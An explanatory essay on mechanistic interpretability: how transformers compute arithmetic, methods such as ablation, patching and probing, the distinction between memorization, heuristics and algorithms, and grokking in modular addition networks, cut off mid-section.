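# Heuristics or algorithms: what neural networks learn, and what it says about their behavior in new situations

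## How transformers compute and what "out of distribution" means

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers show the network examples, and a training procedure changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The procedure checks only the outputs, not how the network computes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that two networks can compute identical outputs in very different ways, one by a method that also works in other situations and the other by a brittle shortcut.

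The difference between a heuristic and an algorithm matters mainly when the inputs change. A network that adds correctly up to 100 may or may not add correctly up to 1,000. A chatbot that did well on every safety test may have acquired a general disposition or, as Barez and colleagues warn, a shallow policy that fails when circumstances change. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the internal workings of networks to find out which procedure they run. Much of its work concerns the transformer, the design used in ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Simple arithmetic is a good task for studying how a transformer computes.

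### From "6 + 8 =" to "14"

When Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is given the prompt "6+8=", it first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with. The five tokens here are a marker for the start of the text, "6", "+", "8" and "=". Every whole number up to 999 is a single token, so the model can produce the answer as one token.

A lookup table then turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, its embedding. From here on the model keeps one such list for each position in the prompt and updates it through 32 layers. This running internal state has the name residual stream. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), and both add their output to the state instead of replacing it. Leaving aside a rescaling step:

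state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The final state is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers added. This lets researchers ask how much any one part contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention part has several heads, and in each head every position produces three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. At the "=" position, the head multiplies the query number by number with the key of each position so far and adds up the products to get one matching score per position. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and averages the values using these weights. It then multiplies the result by more learned weights and adds it to the state at "=". If the keys of "6" and "8" match the query well, information about both numbers reaches "=". A position can receive information only from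 itself and earlier positions, so the "6" position never receives anything about the 8. The "8" position has access to both numbers and could in principle compute the whole sum, which "=" would then only need to copy.

The MLP works on each position separately and has roughly 14,000 neurons per layer in this model. In the standard design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and passes it through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the result, called its activation, and adds them to the state. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums together, which makes it easier to combine two inputs such as a 6 and an 8.

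After the last layer, the model compares the state at "=" with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token a score, called its logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. The model answers "14" if that token's logit is higher than every other token's. Each neuron can raise the logits of some answers and lower those of others, and the answer depends on their combined effect, so a single neuron rarely has to determine the answer alone.

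Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed that attention carries the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers compute the result. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested a similar account on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model above. For nearly the first half of the layers, they blocked all exchange between positions by replacing each position's state with its average over many other sums that had the same token there. They then let the last position receive information for only two layers, after which it had to work alone. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still got 99.5% of the cases that the full model had right. On sums of two numbers the figure was 85%, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was 77%, so this account is incomplete for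 the simplest sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the sum in Llama-3.1-8B to the last position around layer 18.

### Testing what a part does

Such work often aims to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that carries out a particular computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into those that only observe the network and those that intervene in it. These two kinds of method support different claims.

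The crudest intervention is ablation, which means removing or neutralizing part of a network and checking how its performance changes. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP and set their activations to zero. Accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead silenced all the neurons in that MLP except these 28, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons thus account for most of what this MLP contributes to addition, although addition also depends on the attention heads and the other layers.

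An ablation can make a part of the network look more or less important than it is. Zeroing a part destroys all the information it carries, relevant or not, and can push the network into a state that no real input produces. An important part can also look dispensable because other parts compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components that do little until a researcher disables the usual ones, and then compensate for much of what was lost (about 70% in one study).

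Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves an internal value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value during a run on a second prompt. If the two prompts differ in a single respect, any change in the answer comes from that difference. Feucht and colleagues saved the state at the last position of a prompt such as "two days after Monday" and inserted it into a run on "five days after Thursday". When they did this at layer 15, the model answered Saturday, two days after Thursday, in 81% of trials. The state at that layer evidently carried the "two" but not yet the "Monday". From about layer 18 on, the same operation transferred the finished answer, Wednesday. Refinements such as distributed alignment search replace only the part of the state that carries a chosen quantity.

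The direction of the patch also matters. If copying a value from a working prompt into the run on a corrupted prompt restores the behavior, that value is sufficient for the behavior, given everything else in that run. If copying a value from the corrupted prompt into the working run breaks the behavior, the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. When two parts can each produce the behavior alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing.

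A probe is a small classifier (or, for a quantity such as a sum, a small regression) that a researcher trains to read something from the network's internal state without changing it. If a probe can recover the sum from the state at "=", then the state contains the sum in some form, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can read a value that the output doesn't depend on. The network takes three numbers and outputs their total. Its first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, its second holds the sum of all three, and its third holds the last number. Given 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe can read the sum of 1 and 2 perfectly from the first unit, which is consistent with a network that adds the first two numbers and then the third. Patching shows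 that this network doesn't work that way. Suppose we run it on 4, 5 and 6, take the 9 from the first unit, and insert it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. A network that added in two steps would now output 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still outputs 6 because its output depends only on the second unit.

Large models show the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared internal features that both a probe and the model relied on with features that mattered only to the probe. Removing the shared features often flipped the model's output, while disturbing the others changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior. Probes do sometimes find what a model uses, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviewed studies with evidence on both sides. A successful probe is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the model.

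Even interventions seldom explain a behavior completely. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behavior it is meant to cover. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompt the researcher tested. This second limit matters more for predicting what a network will do in a new situation.

### What counts as a new situation

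Suppose we train a small network on 8,000 of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, picked at random, and hold out the other 2,000 as a test. The training distribution is the range of inputs the examples are drawn from and how often each kind comes up. If 37 + 58 is one of the held-out sums, it is new to the network but still in distribution, because it was as likely as any other sum to be picked for training. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs whose range or mixture differs from the training data in a way we can state.

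Statisticians distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the right answer to a given input, and *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses this distinction to classify experiments on language models. A change in the inputs alone is called covariate shift. Shifts in arithmetic are always of this kind, since 6 + 8 is 14 wherever it appears. The inputs can still change in several ways, and a network can perform well under one and fail under another.

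The test numbers can be larger than any in the training data, as when a network trained on numbers up to 99 is given 340 + 512.

The input can be longer than any in training. For example, a network trained to add two numbers at a time might be given 6 + 8 + 3 + 9 + 2, where each number appeared in training and the total is within the training range. Staying correct on such inputs is called length generalization. Larger numbers can also make the input longer, depending on how they are split into tokens. For Llama, 340 is one token, just like 6, but a network that reads digit by digit has to handle larger numbers and longer inputs at once.

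The proportions of different kinds of cases can also change without any new kind appearing, which is called subpopulation shift. Suppose 90% of the training sums involve no carrying and 10% do, and the network gets 99% of the first kind right and 60% of the second. Its score on a held-out test with the same proportions is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60, or about 95%. If the proportions are reversed, the same network scores about 64%. A high average can therefore hide a weakness on rare cases. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes subpopulation shift by treating the training data as a weighted blend of domains. *Contextures* (2025) distinguishes it from shifts where the test includes inputs that could never have appeared in training.

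Finally, the setting around the task can change. A network that learned from bare sums might have to work out how many apples Ana has if she had six and bought eight. Feucht and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B offer an imperfect comparison of this kind. The model answered 97% of plain sums correctly but only 65% of questions such as "What month is six months after August?", which also requires adding 6 and 8. It was right every time when the answer fell within the same calendar year, but 55% of the time when it had to go past December and start again from January. Most of the difficulty seems to come from this extra step rather than the new setting.

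Another problem with this comparison is that nobody outside Meta knows how many questions about months Llama saw in training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes how hard it is to define truly out-of-distribution data for models trained on such huge collections of text. It instead uses a small model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so any typo would be new to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) also trains its own models, to vary task, length and format separately. Small models are very different from commercial chatbots, but researchers can at least tell which inputs are new to the model.

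### Two networks that agree until they don't

Two versions of the network trained on numbers from 0 to 99 could learn different rules. One uses ordinary addition, and the other also adds but starts again from zero at 200. The largest sum in the training range is 99 + 99 = 198, so both versions give the same answers to all 10,000 sums, and no held-out test from that range can distinguish them. The training data underspecify the rule because both versions fit them equally well. For 150 + 120, however, the first version gives 270 and the second gives 70.

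Trying that sum would expose the difference at once, but someone would have to think of trying it. Whether the networks' internals could reveal the difference beforehand, while the two still agree on everything, depends on how the second network is built. If it represents every total as a position on a circle with 200 places, the limit is part of how it computes each sum, and a researcher who works out the representation can predict the 70. If it has a separate part that subtracts 200 when a total reaches 200, that part stays idle on every sum in the training range, so ablating it there would change nothing.

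## What separates a memorized answer, a heuristic and an algorithm

At least three kinds of mechanism could answer the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Memorization means storing particular inputs and their answers, without a rule that covers other inputs. A network that memorized the 8,000 training sums would hold the equivalent of a table with 8,000 entries and would have no basis for answering the other 2,000.

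A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favors some outputs, but doesn't settle the answer alone. For 36 + 59, one heuristic might respond whenever the first number is between 35 and 39 and the second is between 55 and 59. Such sums fall between 90 and 98, so the heuristic supports those nine answers. Another might respond whenever the last digits are 6 and 9, and support every answer ending in 5. Only 95 gets support from both. A bag of heuristics is a mechanism in which many heuristics each add a little support to some outputs, and the network produces the output with the most support.

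In this invented case, a bag of 500 rules can answer all 10,000 sums correctly. Splitting each input's 100 possible values into blocks of five gives 20 × 20 = 400 range rules, and the pairs of last digits give another 10 × 10 = 100 rules. A range rule narrows the answer to nine consecutive numbers, and the last-digit rule identifies the right one because no two of the nine end in the same digit.

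An algorithm is a procedure that uses the same steps to give the correct output for every input in a stated domain. In column addition, for example, you add the digits in each column from right to left and carry a one whenever a column reaches ten. This works for whole numbers of any length.

### Four ways to tell them apart

Memorized answers, heuristics and algorithms differ in which inputs they cover, how long a full description is, how many inputs use the same parts of the mechanism, and what they do with inputs outside the training range.

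| | Memorized training sums | Bag of 500 heuristics | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums covered | The 8,000 in training | All 10,000 up to 99 + 99 | All sums of whole numbers |
| Length | 8,000 entries | 500 rules | 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying |
| Sharing of parts | Each entry serves one sum | Each range rule serves 25 sums, each last-digit rule 100 | Every sum uses the same procedure |
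| Output for 340 + 512 | None | Equal support for every answer ending in 2 | 852 |

A held-out test would expose the memorized table, but it probably wouldn't distinguish the heuristics from column addition. Each range rule covers 25 sums, and about 20 of them would be in the training data, enough to learn the rule.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that imitates intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. This machine, known as Blockhead, is an extreme case of memorization. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) contrast it with a network that has found a procedure for a whole class of inputs. They point out that the estimated length of a small network's shortest full description typically falls when the network switches from memorizing to generalizing.

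Their simplest example of shared parts is the induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". An early attention head has marked the position of "Jordan" as coming right after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later head finds the position with that mark and copies "Jordan" from it. The same two heads can complete "Harry Potter" or a repeated string of random tokens. A stored link from "Michael" to "Jordan" would help with only one name, and would give the wrong answer in a text about Michael Faraday.

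### Marr's three levels

People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether a network "really adds", because they are describing the network at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply them to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, or in a network the weights and units.

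Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which is why the total doesn't depend on the order of the items. One register might do this in decimal with gears and another in binary with transistors.

The bag of 500 heuristics also has three correct descriptions. It adds numbers up to 99, it combines a range with a last digit, and it consists of 500 units that each respond to a narrow pattern. Two people may therefore agree on the facts even if one reports that the network has learned addition and the other reports that it has learned only heuristics. Mechanistic interpretability itself is hard to assign to one level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) describes it as strongest at the implementation level, while *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes its aim as finding an algorithmic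 process.

Some disagreements remain even when people are describing the same level, because a description at any level can be wrong. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. The accuracy of a procedure that counted every list correctly wouldn't depend on how common the answer is, so "it counts" was a poor description of GPT-4 even at the computational level.

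The levels also don't match one to one, since a single algorithm can have many implementations and a single circuit can fit several algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count to detect duplicates. For each procedure, they produced 100 transformers with different designs and weights, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks' internal representations and scored each pair of procedures from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that their networks were harder to tell apart. Networks with the same procedure scored high, while the average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Whether two sorting networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how finely we define an algorithm.

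### Three hard cases

Adding zero to six days to a day of the week gives only 49 possible questions, so a network could store all the answers. The complete table fits the definition of memorization, but also that of an algorithm, since it gives the correct output for every input in its domain by the same step, a lookup. Coverage therefore can't distinguish the two, and there are no new inputs to test. Length is a poor guide too, since 49 entries may take less space than the machinery for a general rule. The table still counts as memorization because each entry serves only one question.

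Length distinguishes a table from a rule again when the task is larger. If the cycle has 113 places instead of seven, the table needs 12,769 entries, while the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the total reaches 113" stays as short as before. Column addition also uses a small table, the 100 sums of two single digits, so an algorithm can include memorized facts.

A carry-lookahead adder, a common component of computer chips, complicates the distinction between heuristics and algorithms in a different way. Column addition works out the carries one after another, so it takes longer for longer numbers. The lookahead adder works them all out at once from local rules about the binary digits. A column receives a carry if its right-hand neighbor contains two ones. It also receives one if the column two places to the right contains two ones and the column in between contains at least one, and so on.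 An adder for 8-digit binary numbers needs 36 such rules, and one for 64 digits needs 2,080.

Few people would deny that the 8-digit adder runs an algorithm, because one short recipe produces the right list of rules for any number of digits. Complexity theorists call a family of circuits uniform when a single program can generate the circuit for every input size. But the adder fails the test of shared parts, because different sums trigger different rules, and it fails at length generalization, because it has no place for a ninth digit. An engineer who examined its rules one by one might also report a bag of heuristics, since each rule responds to one pattern and none of them adds.

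This suggests measuring the shortest recipe that generates the parts instead of counting the parts. By that measure the 500 heuristics are also compact, because their blocks are all the same size. Rules that a network learns from data may overlap irregularly and leave gaps, in which case the shortest recipe may be almost as long as the full list. For networks trained on modular addition, however, researchers have proposed a short recipe, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. A short recipe still doesn't guarantee good behavior outside the original range. An engineer can use it to build a wider adder, but this doesn't change the 8-digit adder.

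In the last case, a program does column addition but always drops the carry from the hundreds column, so it answers 640 + 512 with 152. The program is short, takes the same steps every time, and handles many inputs that nobody has tried. But it is wrong on about half of all pairs of numbers up to 999, because they add up to 1,000 or more. A rough bag of heuristics could easily score higher. If an algorithm for addition must be correct on every input, this program doesn't qualify, although a single repair would fix all its errors on these pairs. On the same pairs, it is also a perfect algorithm for a different task, addition that starts again from zero at 1,000.

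A small transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict the next turn of taxis in Manhattan may be a real example. Its turns were nearly always legal, but some of its routes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true street map. Queloz and Beckmann dispute this in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), citing their own forthcoming analysis with Freitas. They report that the network contains an accurate map and that its errors come from the mechanism that locates the taxi on it. When the destination is twice as far away as in training, or detours accumulate, the mechanism's signal is too weak, and noise can activate the wrong intersection.

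Errors should cluster in particular places if the map is wrong, but depend more on how far the route departs from the training routes if the locating mechanism is at fault.

### The heuristics hypothesis

The heuristics hypothesis, proposed in 2024, treats heuristics as the basic unit of everything a network does, while most researchers treat them as one kind of mechanism among several. On this view, each layer contains many simple learned functions, such as logical conditions, small calculations and lookups, and later layers use their results. A network generalizes when it combines these functions in ways that never occurred in training. It may also search or plan, but the search itself would consist of heuristics. Larger models would improve mostly by learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them. "Heuristic" has a wider meaning here than in the definition above, because it includes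 a lookup that determines the answer on its own, such as one that returns Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower.

The main objection is that the hypothesis rules out too little, because enough simple functions can reproduce any computation, including column addition. The author admitted this but said one claim could still turn out to be false, namely that people, probably with help from AI, will be able to understand a network once they have broken it down into heuristics. A critic replied that this claim doesn't follow from the hypothesis, since a computer is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand. The critic suggested adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones and affects fewer than five later ones. The author agreed that such limits would strengthen the hypothesis but wanted more experiments before choosing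 any.

The objection seems right about the general hypothesis, though narrower versions can be tested. One commenter gave the example of shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded short shifts better than longer ones, which the commenter took as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. It was also unusually good at a shift of 13, which looks more like memorization because that shift is by far the most common in ordinary text. The person who proposed the hypothesis suggested that the model might have separate heuristics for single steps, such as a to b and b to c, and a limited ability to chain them. Researchers could look for those parts inside the network. But if the chaining worked for every shift, the model would have a table of 26 steps and a rule for repeating them, which is an algorithm by the definition used here.

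### Learning speed as a criterion

Two algorithms can give the same output for every possible input, so no behavioral test can separate them. For example, doubling a number and then adding two gives the same result as adding one and then doubling, since 2x + 2 = 2(x + 1). Researchers usually try to tell such algorithms apart by looking inside the network for the intermediate value, 2x or x + 1. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, objects that researchers have found such intermediate values in only a handful of cases, and proposes looking at how quickly the network learns related tasks.

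Suppose a network has learned to map 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10, and we now train it further on either 4x + 2 or 4x + 4. If it computes the answers as 2x + 2, learning 4x + 2 requires changing one constant, while learning 4x + 4 requires changing two. If it computes them as 2(x + 1), learning 4x + 4, or 4(x + 1), requires changing one constant, while learning 4x + 2, or 4(x + ½), requires changing two. If it has memorized the four answers, it has to change all four for either task and should learn neither faster.

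Morrison trained two small networks on the original task, identical except for their random starting weights, and then retrained them on six related tasks. The first learned tasks like 4x + 4 faster, and the second learned tasks like 4x + 2 faster. By this criterion, the first network can't be running 2x + 2 but might be running 2(x + 1), while the second can't be running 2(x + 1) but might be running 2x + 2. With only two networks, the experiment illustrates the criterion more than it tests it. The criterion also implies, as Morrison accepts, that which algorithm a network implements depends partly on its training data and on the rule that adjusts its weights.

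*Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (2021) sets a stricter standard than Morrison's. According to the paper, prior knowledge usually just speeds up learning on a new task, whereas an algorithm needs no relearning because only the data-specific operations have to change. The standards apply to different situations, since Morrison changes the function the network has to compute, while the 2021 paper keeps the problem and changes the instance. Learning speed may therefore help predict what further training will do to a network, but it is little help in predicting how the network will handle new inputs without further training.

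### What would justify trust

Queloz and Beckmann consider a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't show whether the model will be right this time. They argue that the answer depends on how the model is organized internally. On their account, a model understands what it is doing when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that matches the relevant structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers across a specified range of cases.

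Some of this structure applies only to particular content. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, a description of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and they traced this answer through an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed that representation, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a sign of a competing diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this evidence justifies trusting the model only on similar diagnoses. They think circuitry that doesn't depend on content justifies broader trust, and cite the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help with addition and also contribute to answering questions about months.

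A model that contains such circuitry may not use it, may apply it incorrectly, or may produce an output determined by other mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Rai and colleagues on language models that failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

They also reject the inference that if an answer depends on a heuristic, no sound procedure produced it. They call this the heuristic exclusion fallacy. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, appears to solve 36 + 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. Researchers still disagree about whether such combinations in language models amount to an algorithm. Judging whether a procedure is sound in this sense doesn't require settling that disagreement,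 because soundness comes in degrees and applies to a particular task and range of cases.

The difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is also one of degree, and it depends on the chosen domain. The 500 heuristics give the correct answer for every sum of two numbers up to 99, so they are as dependable as column addition in that domain. But they cover only 1% of all pairs of numbers up to 999.

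## Modular addition: small networks that learn a general procedure

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 13, 9 + 7 gives 3, because 16 is three more than 13. Weekdays work this way with modulus 7 and months with modulus 12, though a language model may handle them differently from a small network trained on modular addition. The inputs for modulus 13 run from 0 to 12, so there are only 169 possible questions and no larger numbers to test. Researchers can therefore test a network on every question and compare each answer with what a proposed mechanism predicts.

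### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They gave it a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right and most of the others wrong, as one would expect from memorization. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022.

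The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure the finished network used, then measured how much of it was present in earlier versions. Until about epoch 1,400, the network only memorized. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the general procedure developed alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed in this period, but removing the procedure's contribution to the output hurt performance on the training pairs more and more. The network was coming to rely on the procedure even for answers it had memorized. The memorized answers faded between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and held-out accuracy jumped only then.

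The usual explanation involves weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks all the weights. According to Barez and colleagues, a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete, and weight decay favors the one that produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing after further training on too few examples. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data the delay before generalizing disappeared. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which used very small networks, the jump to generalization came anywhere between about epoch 320 and epoch 760, depending on the random seed.

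### The Clock procedure

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, which later researchers named the Clock, treats numbers as angles. To add 9 and 7 modulo 13, we place the numbers 0 to 12 evenly around a circle, about 27.7° apart, so 9 is at 249.2° and 7 is at 193.8°. These angles add up to 443.1°, which is a full turn plus 83.1°, the position of 3. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the network needs no separate step to start again from zero.

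A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. It can then add two angles x and y by multiplying these numbers:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The network's embeddings represent the inputs a and b as cosines and sines, which the attention and MLP layers multiply together. The output weights hold the cosine and sine for every candidate answer c. The network multiplies these by the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b and adds the two products, which gives c a score of cos(2π(c − a − b)/n), where n is the modulus. The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

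The numbers can also go around the circle in a different order. At frequency f, going from one number to the next moves f places around the circle instead of one. Each such circle is a Fourier feature, and the network adds up the scores from several of them:

score of c = sum over frequencies f of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

For modulus 13, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, 1.00, but the numbers next to it score 0.89. Frequency 5 puts neighboring numbers far apart, so adding it lowers the neighbors' total scores.

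| Distance of c from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 6 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

The best wrong answer now scores 0.69 against 2.00, so the lead has grown from 0.11 to 1.31.

The network with modulus 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula with these five accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed everything else, its predictions got slightly better. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from a formula that used one frequency per neuron, and the accuracy didn't change.

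Other networks learn similar features. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a few dominant frequencies in both transformers and plain MLPs trained with modulus 97. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that showing circles can solve the task doesn't explain why training finds them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output weights grows fastest and ends up dominating the neuron. We can therefore expect training to produce circles,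 but their particular frequencies depend on the random starting weights.

### The Pizza procedure

The Clock has to multiply a number derived from a by one derived from b, which attention can help it do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it could only add the two embeddings together. Both learned addition modulo 59, the second using a method the researchers named the Pizza.

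The Pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two inputs. The midpoint of 9 and 7 lies in the direction halfway between them, at 221.5°. The MLP doubles this angle to 443.1°, which is 83.1° after subtracting a full turn, again the position of 3. When the two numbers are more than half a circle apart, the midpoint points opposite to the average of their angles, but doubling removes this 180° difference because twice 180° is a full turn.

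Unlike the two inputs, the midpoint usually lies inside the circle. If x and y are the two angles, its coordinates are

(cos x + cos y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)

(sin x + sin y)/2 = cos((x − y)/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

The first factor is the same in both lines and sets the distance from the center. It carries over into the score:

score of c = sum over f of |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n)

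The Pizza algorithm's support for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are on each circle, while the Clock's is the same for every pair. If the inputs are nearly opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is close to the center, so its direction hardly affects the output.

With modulus 13 and frequencies 1 and 5, for example, 6 + 6 and 9 + 3 both give 12. For 6 + 6, both factors are 1, so the right answer scores 2.00 and the best wrong one 0.69, as in the Clock. For 9 + 3, the factors are 0.12 and 0.57, so the right answer scores 0.69 and the best wrong one 0.41. This lead is about a fifth of the lead for 6 + 6. The network would still answer correctly, but a much smaller disturbance could change the answer.

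Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the formula predicted. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary transformer got every pair right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs.

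The Pizza formula is less accurate for an undamaged network. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with fixed attention that was correct on every pair. The Pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for 98%. The researchers traced the difference to a weaker second signal in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. Numbers on opposite sides of one circle are close together on the circle with twice the frequency. With modulus 13, for example, 3 and 9 are nearly opposite at frequency 1 but adjacent at frequency 2. The second signal therefore adds support where the main one provides little. Someone who knew only the main frequencies would have predicted weak spots that the full network mostly doesn't have.

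### Neurons that each favor some answers

Yip and colleagues also worked out how the MLP doubles an angle. Each neuron is a heuristic by the definition used here. It becomes active when the midpoint lies within a quarter turn of its preferred direction, and then raises the scores of answers near twice that direction and lowers the scores of others.

Together, though, the neurons approximate a simple formula. Their preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and the sum of their contributions approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The exact value of this integral is proportional to the cosine in the score. In the network the researchers examined most closely, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5%. Not every network fit the pattern. In 100 of the 151 they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input weights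 as in its output weights.

A similar network, with modulus 23 and 512 neurons, works like a majority vote, according to He and colleagues. Each neuron contributes the correct cosine plus error terms that depend on its preferred direction. When the directions are evenly spread, most errors cancel. For an idealized version that uses all frequencies equally, they proved that two false peaks remain, at twice the first input and twice the second, each half as high as the correct one. With modulus 13, the runners-up for 9 + 7 would be 5 and 1. The mechanism therefore predicts the most likely mistakes as well as the network's answer.

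After training, they also replaced the neurons' usual function, which turns negative values into zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, or chance, with the cube. By their account, only the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike contributes to the answer, and the cube has no such part.

A short recipe generates all of the neurons in such a network, which is to choose a few frequencies and spread the preferred directions evenly around each circle. The network gets every pair right by the same steps, so it is an algorithm for this domain, though one could also call it a bag of heuristics.

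### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

By 2023, researchers had found at least two procedures that networks learn for modular addition, which suggested that understanding one network might not help much in understanding another. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that these are versions of a single procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

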